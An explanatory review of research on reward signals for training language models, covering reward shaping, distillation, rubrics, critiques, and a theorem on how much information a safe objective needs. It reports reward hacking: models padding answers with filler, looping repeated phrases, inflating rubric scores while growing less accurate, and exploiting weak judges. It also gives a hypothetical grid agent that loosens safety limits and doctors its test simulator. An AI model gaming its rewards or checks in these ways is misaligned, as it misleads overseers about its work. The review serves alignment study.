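Suppose the potential is the scorer's rating, which starts at 0.5 and drops to 0 when the attempt ends. Steps rated 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 then receive extra rewards of 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and ending the attempt receives −0.9. The total is −0.5. Every other attempt at the same problem has the same total, because each intermediate rating is added once and subtracted once. Filler steps therefore don't change the total, and only the reward for the final answer differs between attempts. The best policy, or way of behaving, is the same with and without the extra rewards.

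*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the potential must be zero wherever an attempt can end. Elsewhere it need not be accurate, and even random numbers would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may favour an inferior policy unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to such rewards.

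Shaping rewards can thus have any number of raw bits without changing which behaviour is best. But a good potential contains information about how to reach the goal, such as the remaining distance, which can speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that uses the potential to set its initial value estimates. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the external rewards.

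The guarantee covers the best policy but not the time it takes to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, so a run with a fixed budget could end with a worse model. Shaping has no effect if GRPO gives each attempt a single advantage, because subtracting the group mean removes the −0.5 that all attempts share. It can help only if the algorithm credits steps or tokens separately. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a version of shaping for language models that spreads information about the end of an attempt over individual tokens.

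### Three rewards under one algorithm

If density alone made rewards harder to optimise, distillation should be harder to optimise than process rewards. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a final project for a Stanford course, compared distillation and process rewards with outcome rewards. Every run used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics, and only the reward and the number of trainable parameters varied. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

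| Reward | Values per attempt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | one | 52% |
| Process | one per line of text | 48% at its peak, then 0% |
| Distillation | one per token | 43% |

The process rewards came from Math-Shepherd, an existing step scorer trained without human labels. It rated how plausible each line was and had no access to the answer key. Accuracy peaked between training steps 20 and 40, then collapsed in all 18 runs. Solutions grew to the 1,536-token limit and no longer contained a final answer.

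Longer solutions received more credit because of how the algorithm calculated it. The algorithm compared each line's rating with the group average, then credited the line with its own result plus those of all later lines. Average lines added nothing to the total and above-average lines raised it, so a long series of easy lines that the scorer rated highly could receive more credit than a finished solution.

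The sums also made the updates too large. The spread of the advantages peaked at about nine times the spread under distillation. This peak came at step 28 on average, before most solutions had become long, so Gernitis concludes that oversized updates pushed the model towards the hack. By the end, all the attempts in a group were similar filler with nearly equal ratings, so the dense reward gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

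Distillation also lengthened attempts to the token limit, but they still contained answers, as the teacher's solutions did. However, Gernitis did not sum the distillation rewards over later tokens, so the comparison changed both the number of rewards and how the algorithm combined them. It shows that the denser reward can be more stable, but not how process rewards would have performed without the summing.

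This is one student's work on one small model and one type of task. The test set had only 100 problems, which gives a margin of about 5 points. Dividing solutions at line breaks produced unusually many steps, and Gernitis suggests trying a length penalty or a better way to divide the text. Rewarding changes in the rating, as in potential-based shaping, would be another obvious test.

The collapse fits published work. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer attempts or delay their ending. Ng and colleagues' theorem also gives reason to expect such failures, because a sum of plausibility ratings is not a change in potential.

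Gernitis set out to test the bit counts themselves. If distillation puts more information into a model, the model should need a larger LoRA add-on to hold it. The smallest add-on matched full training under all three rewards, within the margin of error. Gernitis takes this as evidence that the information in the reward does not determine the capacity needed. But each outcome run supplied only 1,600 verdicts, and by the project's own estimates the smallest add-on could hold about 300,000 bits or more, so it may have had enough room for whatever distillation supplied.

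### Distillation carries information about the teacher

The token reward compares the teacher's probability with the student's. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out that the formula includes no verifier, so the reward doesn't directly measure whether the teacher is right. Any information the reward carries about the intended objective has to come through the teacher.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had already improved. The teacher was the same model before that improvement. The student received a reward for every token, but it lost essentially all its gains in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family caused almost the same decline, although it scored slightly higher than the student on the tests.

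Equally dense feedback can also help if the teacher has been trained on pass-or-fail verdicts. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in three ways. The model scored 75.9% on MATH-500 after direct training on verdicts, and 71.5% after distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. It scored 79.3% when they trained that teacher on verdicts before distilling it.

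The last result is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The larger model started with more knowledge and found correct solutions more often, so it learned more from the same labelled problems, and distillation passed some of this to the student. Sang and colleagues found the same order with Llama models, where distilling from an untrained teacher almost nine times the student's size still worked less well than training the student directly.

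Li and colleagues also measured how well the token rewards track correctness by averaging them over each attempt and comparing correct attempts with incorrect ones. The correct attempt had the higher average in 73% of comparisons with one teacher and 75% with another. If either attempt is equally likely beforehand to be the correct one, a ranking that is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits about which one is correct. A perfect verifier would provide one bit. The individual rewards may contain more information than their average, but thousands of values per attempt don't amount to thousands of bits about correctness.

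The teacher that scored 75% did not improve the student, while the other did. Li and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful teacher's rewards pulled the parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancelled each other out, though they have not tested this.

Zhan and colleagues found less reliable teachers when they used total rewards instead of averages. Depending on the models and the task, the teacher favoured a wrong attempt over a correct one on 22% to 66% of prompts. A rate above 50% means the signal is inverted, like that of a verifier with a negative J. Larger teachers were not always better. On one set of difficult knowledge questions, an 8-billion-parameter teacher favoured the wrong attempt on 60% of prompts and a 32-billion-parameter teacher did so on 66%.

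*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam et al., 2026) describes two ways such a teacher misleads the student. The teacher may give a low probability to a correct solution that takes an unfamiliar approach, and distillation then trains the student not to use it. Or it may give a high probability to a plausible but wrong solution, in which case nothing pushes the student away from the error.

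The remedy uses a verifier to decide when to apply the teacher's feedback. If an attempt earns an above-average reward from the verifier, the method includes it in the distillation update only if the teacher gives the whole text a higher probability than the student does. It includes any other attempt only if the teacher gives the whole text a lower probability than the student does.

The share of tokens that passed this gate fell from about 90% to 70% during training, yet the student improved more than with ordinary distillation. It averaged 46.9 over six tests, compared with 44.0 for ordinary distillation. When the tests allowed longer answers, the scores were 53.7 and 50.9, and the untrained student scored 45.6. Removing rewards helped because the verifier supplied information about correctness that the teacher lacked. The main results compare only distillation methods, so they don't show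 how much the student would have improved from the verdicts alone. Both methods made the student worse at following instructions.

Other researchers combine the two signals differently. *Verify Before You Distill* uses the verifier to check the teacher's own attempts at a problem before using the teacher's feedback on that problem. *DiffGate* (2026) applies the teacher's guidance to selected failed attempts. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the verifier's verdicts to set how strongly the student follows the teacher on each group of attempts.

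### Can a student game its teacher?

Thinking Machines Lab calls the token reward "unhackable", in the sense that a low KL divergence always means behaviour that is desirable by the teacher model's standard. However, the teacher's behaviour may not be what the designers want. When the student's text changes the teacher's predictions, a low divergence also does not guarantee desirable behaviour even by the teacher's standard.

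*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) describes students that fell into loops, including one that wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The share of attempts with loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. A phrase becomes more predictable to a language model each time it recurs. After sixteen repetitions, the divergence between student and teacher had dropped by a factor of 63. When the researchers had the teacher continue from these loops, it repeated them in 93% of cases.

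The reward therefore barely penalizes a loop once the student is in one. Thinking Machines Lab's version also credits each token only with its own reward, so a token that leads into a loop gets no penalty for what follows. This is reward hacking even though nobody trained a separate reward model.

The same study gives another reason not to equate the number of tokens with the amount of information. When Yu and colleagues trained a student on only the 60% of positions where it agreed most with the teacher, it solved 7.2% of test problems. It solved 14.6% when trained on the 20% where it disagreed most. The teacher provides little new information at positions where the two models already agree.

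Long attempts make the teacher less informative as well. Li and colleagues cut off students' solutions at different points and let the teacher finish them. When the cut came after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. Distillation was stable in Gernitis's project, but attempts there stopped at 1,536 tokens, so it may not be stable on long tasks.

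### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher may also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then train a student model, which never receives the instruction about cats, to imitate 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal after training, it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

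The training data contains no mention of cats. But the teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, so the numbers carry information about the instruction. A three-digit number has up to 10 raw bits, and even a tiny dependence on the instruction can add up over thousands of examples. The filter checks only the format of the answers, so it cannot remove a statistical trace in the choice of numbers.

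Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Training with a medium-sized LoRA add-on raised the share of their Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect was weaker with much larger or smaller add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

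They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, which seems well supported for the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it's unclear whether the conclusion holds there, because they trained those models through OpenAI's service and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service adjusts its models. Even if the conclusion is right, developers could still encounter the effect, because LoRA is a common training method. The students in these experiments imitated finished text from the teacher, so the results don't show whether token-by-token rewards on a student's own writing would also transmit traits.

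## Rubrics and written critiques

A token reward shows how strongly a teacher model would have favoured or avoided each token, but not why. Developers can instead put their standards into words. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge model checks an output against each one, usually answering yes or no. A critique is a written comment on one output. Both can have more raw bits than a single verdict, and a long critique can have hundreds.

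### The information in a rubric score

Rubrics can provide a reward for open-ended tasks that have no answer key. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer explains when to call an ambulance. The judge model gives each criterion a 1 if the answer meets it and a 0 if not. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

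reward = Σ (weight × judgement) ÷ Σ weight

Ten yes-or-no judgements have 1,024 possible patterns, so they carry at most 10 raw bits. They reach that limit only if each judgement is equally likely to be yes or no and the judgements are independent. If the judge is equally likely to form a good or a bad overall impression, and each judgement matches that impression 90% of the time, the ten judgements carry about 5.7 raw bits. One of these bits reveals the impression, and the rest describe random departures from it.

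Adding up the judgements loses more information. If ten yes-or-no judgements have equal weights, their total has only 11 possible values, and it carries just 2.7 bits even when the judgements are independent and evenly balanced. The training algorithm usually receives only this total.

These bits give no direct information about qualities the rubric omits. If the rubric doesn't check accuracy, two answers that meet the same criteria get the same reward even if one contains a dangerous falsehood. Before training, a rubric score may still be indirect evidence of accuracy, because thorough answers tend to be accurate. Training can break this correlation by making answers more thorough without making them more accurate.

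### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such rubrics, which had about 26 criteria per question in a sample they analysed. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models.

The model learned to exploit the weak judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In the medical run, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

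A better judge did not repair the rubric, however. The panel compared the answers of the original model with those of the medical model trained under the stronger judge. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated separate qualities on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
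|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that criteria rewarding an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried only 8.6%. The share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for correctness and avoidance criteria fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it might mislead.

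This explanation rests on correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per configuration. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in medical consultations at two model sizes and in every repeated run. Coverage of the relevant content rose by 5 points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. Without a rubric, judges from one model family preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and judges from another preferred it in nearly all pairs. These judges are also models, so they may share blind spots that a doctor would not have.

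*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) proposes two remedies. The first compares answers separately on each quality, so that a quality with many criteria doesn't outweigh the others. This uses the existing judgements better but adds no information. The second searches overall preference judgements for qualities that the rubric lacks, which can add information because those judgements don't depend on the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score. If both judges apply the same incomplete rubric, that gap can't show what the rubric omits.

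### What the bits in a critique cover

Ord estimates that each token contains about 3 bits of new information for a model that already predicts text well. English uses roughly four tokens for every three words, so this is about 4 bits per word. A 200-word comment would then contain about 800 raw bits, compared with at most one for a pass-or-fail verdict.

Most of those bits are choices of wording. If a reader can recover the content of a comment from its text, the entropy splits into two parts:

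Ent(text | X) = Ent(content | X) + Ent(text | content, X)

Suppose the comment identifies one fault in a 32-step proof. The location of the fault accounts for at most 5 bits. Its cause adds at most 4 bits if there are 16 possible causes, and the standard that the step violates adds at most 3 if there are 8 possible standards. The content is therefore at most 12 bits, so at least 788 of the comment's 800 bits are wording. A comment that covers several faults would have more content, but most of its bits would probably still be wording.

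Two versions of a shorter correction show the difference:

- "Step 4 divides by x, which could be zero, so the proof is incomplete."
- "The proof misses the case x = 0, because the fourth step divides by x."

Each has over 50 raw bits by the same estimate. Both give the location (step 4), the cause (dividing by a number that may be zero) and the standard (a proof must cover every case). A reader of one learns nothing more about the proof from the other, even though its exact wording is hard to predict.

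The standard is the only part of this content that could carry information about the full objective Θ, and it adds none if the model already knows that proofs must cover every case.

A written critique can also amount to a pass/fail verdict. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares three kinds of critique. The first states only that the solution is incorrect, the second adds the right answer, and the third evaluates the solution step by step. The first kind uses the same sentence for every wrong solution, so it contains no more information than a fail.

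Extra words in a critique may even make revisions worse. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had language models revise translations after reading a critic model's comments. Another model rewrote 29,400 comments in a short and a long version, instructed to keep the score, main issue and recommendation. On an automatic measure of quality, the revisions averaged 83.30 with short comments and 80.67 with long ones.

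The long version kept more supporting detail, so the two versions differed in more than wording. A closer test had the rewriting model stay near the original wording, and revisions based on the rewritten comments still scored 1.87 points lower than those based on the originals. Some rewrites lost details or changed the severity of a criticism, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

### When text makes learning faster

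In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) work out how much the content of feedback can matter. Their learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives text about it, but never observes the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each a possible description of the task, and discards those that don't fit the feedback.

In one example, the learner must find a hidden L-step solution, choosing from S options at each step. Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest series of attempts in which the reward for each new attempt could still be uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones. The last column of the table applies their formulas to ten steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

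| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | 10 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | S^L | 10 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 100 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

The bit counts explain much of this. A random first attempt has a 1 in 10 billion chance of passing, so a pass-or-fail verdict on it carries almost no information. The position of the first wrong step carries about half a bit, and correcting that step adds 3.2 bits. The whole solution has 33 bits. A learner can therefore gain a lot from a small amount of well-chosen information, which can be just a step number instead of prose.

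Xu and colleagues prove that if the feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards, learning from text is never harder, by this measure, than learning from rewards. If the measure is finite, the average shortfall of their algorithm, HELiX, from the best possible reward shrinks towards zero over many attempts.

These results depend on several assumptions. The true description must be among the learner's hypotheses. The learner must know what reward each hypothesis implies for each action and be able to judge how well a hypothesis fits a piece of feedback. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that no false hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one. Random error is therefore acceptable, but a critic who consistently praises long answers could make "longer is better" the best-fitting hypothesis.

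The theory also describes a learner that reasons about hypotheses while its parameters stay fixed. A practical version, in which a language model proposes and scores the hypotheses, did better than ordinary prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper. But the proofs don't guarantee that training on critiques would extract the same information.

### How text becomes a parameter update

The update formula in the first section can use a score but not a written critique, so a developer has to convert the critique into a form that training can use. Each way of converting it loses different information.

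One option is to show the model the critique, have it revise its answer, and train it to produce the revision from the original prompt alone. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses this method. The revision keeps whatever the model understood and acted on from the critique but omits the reasons for the change, so the model has to infer the general standard from many examples. The revision also contains choices unrelated to the critique, and training reinforces those too.

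Models often fail to make the changes requested in feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) used a language model to check 842 revisions against the feedback that prompted them. It judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 22% addressed none. Some revisions fixed every listed fault but broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met.

Another option is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher. The teacher is a copy of the model that has the critique in its prompt, so the reward for each token is:

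reward = log p(token | prompt, critique, text so far) − log p(token | prompt, text so far)

In the proof example, the student might give "divide" a probability of 0.6 in step 4. If the critique lowers this to 0.1, the reward is about −1.8. The penalty falls on the faulty step, so this method can preserve the location of the fault as well as the preferred alternative. It loses any part of the critique that doesn't change the model's predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) states the central assumption that the model must do at least as well with the feedback as without it.

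The contents of the teacher's prompt affect training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that including the student's original attempt biased the teacher towards repeating it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) found that raw error messages alone were not enough to train the model effectively when it made a single attempt per problem. Having the teacher first turn the messages into an explanation of what went wrong recovered much of the lost performance.

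In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used self-teaching but gave the teacher worked solutions instead of critiques. Their method matched GRPO with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens, partly because they limited attempts to 1,024 tokens under self-teaching and 16,384 under GRPO.

The simplest conversion reduces the critique to a score. A rating from 1 to 10 works with any standard algorithm, but it keeps at most 3.3 bits and loses the location, the cause and the standard. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that scores capture far less information than critiques. This is certainly true of raw bits, but experiments are needed to show whether the lost bits would have helped.

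### Separating content from extra computation

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* compared its method with a version that told the model only whether an answer was correct. Text feedback generally worked better. But a critique also gives the model more text to process and a more elaborate prompt, and either could help even if the content of the critique were useless. A fair test needs a placebo, such as a critique of a different answer.

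Yen and colleagues came close to this with five models on tasks that require specialist knowledge. They took the criteria that the first answer failed and recorded what share of them a later answer met.

| What the model received | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only new attempts | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict "failed" | 34.4% |
| Critiques from a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
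| Critiques from a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

In this experiment, critiques doubled the share of answers repaired when they contained information about the standard, and otherwise made no difference. Because the rubric also determined the score, the result shows that the models used information about the criteria, but it does not show that the answers improved in ways the criteria left out. The experiment also did not train the models.

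A verdict alone can be enough for a model that can find the cause of the failure on its own. In the same study, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its program had failed raised its success on two sets of coding tasks by 17 to 26 points compared with independent attempts. Two other models gained almost nothing from the same verdict.

Controlled experiments that train on extra information are less encouraging. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, using the model as its own teacher. Accuracy rose by 3.10 points when the teacher's prompt contained a polished solution, by 1.67 points when it contained the answer to a different problem, and by 1.80 points when it contained no answer. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on the solution, and the remaining 1.30 points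 were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of solution.

The model improved even without a reference because the teacher ran in its reasoning mode while the student answered directly, which made their predictions differ. As with random rewards, much of the benefit probably came from abilities the model already had. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that Qwen3-8B still improved substantially when its teacher received wrong solutions or solutions to other problems.

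These experiments used solutions, but experiments with error messages have also found little benefit from the content. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trained a model to write fast code. The model scored 26.3% when its teacher received the results of running the code and 30.4% when the teacher received only the task. The task-only version scored higher in all three runs. The paper suggests that such text may be redundant where the environment already provides detailed numerical rewards.

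İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested small coding models under rules fixed in advance. The models passed the public tests in 10 of 40 difficult cases when given real information about their errors, and in 12 when given a placebo with the same format but without the relevant content. İşcan also trained LoRA add-ons on the error information, but the models then passed in 8 cases, the same number as without training. They passed in 10 when the add-on had learned from errors matched to the wrong tasks. The sample is too small to show that content makes no difference, and larger models may understand error messages better than these, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

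The content of critiques helps most clearly in revision, where the model can read the critique directly. In the controlled training experiments, the relevant content added little or nothing.

### Mistakes by the critic

Rubric judges, like critics, can miss real faults or invent false ones. Measured against the panel's majority view, GPT-4o-mini wrongly counted 10.3% of the medical criteria as met and wrongly rejected 6.8%. Another candidate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly counted 37.1% as met and wrongly rejected only 1.0%. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the false credits from their training runs and found three roughly equally common kinds of error. The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

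Invented faults become more of a problem as the model improves. Suppose a critic notices 80% of real faults and also objects to 20% of sound passages. If half of all passages are faulty, 20% of its objections are wrong, but if only a tenth are faulty, 69% are wrong. Its objections then carry less information about whether a passage is faulty, 0.10 bits per passage instead of 0.28, although the critic hasn't changed.

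Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The original critiques lowered average translation quality from 83.46 to 82.13, while a second attempt without feedback raised it slightly in a smaller test. Revising after a critique improved the German-to-Chinese translations, which started out weak, but damaged the English-to-Spanish ones, which started out much better. The researchers did not count invented faults, so the models may also have overreacted to valid but minor criticisms.

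Critics can also favour answers that merely look better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without feedback. Feedback shifted the changes from style towards substance, such as facts and logic. But a model that judged pairs of answers favoured stylistic changes and sometimes preferred an answer that still contained the original fault. Using that judge's choices as the reward would favour stylistic changes over the corrections that feedback produced.

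Such a preference breaks Xu and colleagues' assumption of unbiased feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on pairs of critiques and revisions may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong. If every critique in the training data leads to a change, the model gets no examples of critiques it should reject.

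## How many bits a safe objective needs, and what the model already knows

The previous sections measured how much information feedback supplies. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an objective that is safe for a very capable AI agent to maximise must contain a very large amount of information about what the designer wants. They argue that nobody could provide that much in practice.

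### The specification theorem

In this model, a true reward expresses the designer's preferences by giving every outcome a value between −1 and 1. It corresponds to the full intended objective, Θ. The agent receives only a proxy reward, which the designer fixes in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If the designer conveys the proxy in a message of k bits, then by the data-processing inequality the proxy contains at most k bits about the true reward.

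Both rewards depend only on the outcome, which can be an entire history. For a coding agent, the outcome includes every future prompt, test result and log. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, for instance by how well they imitate a person's.

Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a safety threshold, which lies between the levels two agents would achieve. The first agent follows an uninformed policy, chosen without any information about the environment or the objective. For example, a robot controlled by a randomly initialised network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The second agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises an uninformed reward, such as the output of another random network, so it would competently rearrange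 the world to suit an arbitrary score. The model is meant for situations in which the second outcome is much worse than the first.

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent could hardly get a code change accepted. A very competent one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many to list in advance.

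The theorem also uses the attainability of an outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. For the agent's average true reward to reach the safety threshold t, the proxy must satisfy:

I(true reward; proxy) ≥ (1 ÷ a) × [t log₂(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))]

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The baseline b is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the term in square brackets is 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits about the objective. At 0.17 bits per preference label, as in the first section's example, that would take more than 13 million labels, even if no two labels gave overlapping information.

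A simplified case shows where the number comes from. Suppose 1% of all outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, the rest have a true reward of 0, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only the outcomes in one group, but the designer doesn't know which group when choosing the proxy reward. The agent will then pick the reachable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

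To be safe half the time, the proxy must give its highest score to a safe outcome in about half of the groups. The designer would need log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per group to identify a safe outcome with certainty, and at least 2.33 bits per group to be right half the time. (In this simple case the baseline is the 1% average, without the standard deviation.) Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the required bits add up over a million groups. Marklund and colleagues compare the result to a contingency plan that has a safe alternative ready whenever earlier choices turn out to be impossible.

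A file of 2.33 million bits takes up less than 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive, so the argument that safe objectives are out of reach rests on larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one history in a hundred is safe, 6.6 bits are enough to identify a safe one, however long the histories are. Terabytes are needed only if safe histories are almost unimaginably rare among all possible ones.

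### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Two histories of the grid that differ in a single log entry would then be as unrelated in value as any other pair. Learning from examples would be impossible, because judging a billion histories would reveal nothing about the value of the next one.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known cells, with the same true reward within each cell and independent rewards between cells. The formula stays the same except that a becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single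 outcome.

That extreme case proves them right, but other cases don't. Suppose each cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in 1,000. An agent could then reach at least one outcome in a given cell 63% of the time. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the lower bound drops to 3.7 bits, and naming a single safe cell, which takes 6.6 bits, would be enough to meet the threshold.

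Large cells may also be unrealistic because they can group outcomes people want with outcomes they don't. The cell "the lights stay on and the tests pass" covers many histories and is easy to reach, but it includes both a well-run grid and one with a doctored simulator. A usable cell has to include the first and exclude the second. How much information the designer must provide therefore depends on how people's preferences divide the possible outcomes and how much of that division the agent already knows.

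Fixing the proxy in advance also greatly increases the number of bits needed. In the simplified case, a designer who waited until the agent had found out which group was reachable would need only 6.6 bits to name a safe outcome in it, instead of millions of bits to prepare for every group. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that ask about outcomes they are unsure of, and on designers updating the objective as they watch the agent work. This requires designers who can recognise a bad outcome in time, which the rater with the empty log could not do, and an agent that still accepts corrections.

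The theorem describes an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which doesn't explicitly maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues say it is an open question when these systems are safe, since they might still behave as if they were maximising an objective.

With weaker optimisation, even a little information can help. A further theorem in the paper, which its authors call Goldilocks' Law, starts from the best uninformed policies, chosen with equal probability, and multiplies the probability of each by exp(λ × expected proxy reward). For small λ, the average true reward changes by approximately

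λ × covariance of proxy reward and true reward

over the starting policies. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore improves on the uninformed baseline if λ is small enough. As long as some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others, a suitable proxy exists for any limit on information above zero, however low. The theorem doesn't say how large the gain is or how a developer could find the right λ. It describes the rising part of the over-optimisation curve, and the specification theorem describes how far the curve can eventually fall.

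### Knowledge from pretraining

The specification theorem limits the total information in the proxy, whatever its source. Feedback doesn't have to supply all of it if the proxy is a pretrained reward model or the pretrained agent itself. Ord estimates that text contains about 3 bits per token, so fewer than 800,000 tokens contain 2.33 million raw bits, and developers train on many millions of times more. Only some of those bits concern what people want, and the fraction is unknown, but people write about few other subjects as often.

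John Wentworth developed the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), which separates knowledge of human values from the ability to point to them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, since it could predict everything they do. But nobody could use those values as a target without knowing where to find them in the simulation. Neural networks seem to make some concepts easier to find. A network trained only to predict may represent "tree" by a single neuron or by one direction in its internal activity, although nobody told it what a tree is.

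Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters at a distance. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, so storing the summary is a better use of a network's limited capacity. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will learn a similarly simple representation of human values.

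If the model already has a concept of the intended objective, feedback only has to select it. Choosing one of a million equally likely concepts takes 20 bits, or about 120 labels at 0.17 bits each, if the labels don't repeat information. The gap between 20 bits and 2.33 million bits is the main reason for optimism about small amounts of feedback. But even if the concept exists, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that training would select it and produce an aligned system. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working.

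Some recent evidence suggests that different models organise values in similar ways. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. They estimated how each of four base models represents each value by comparing the model's internal activity on answers that support the value and answers that oppose it. The pattern of similarities between values was much the same across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84.

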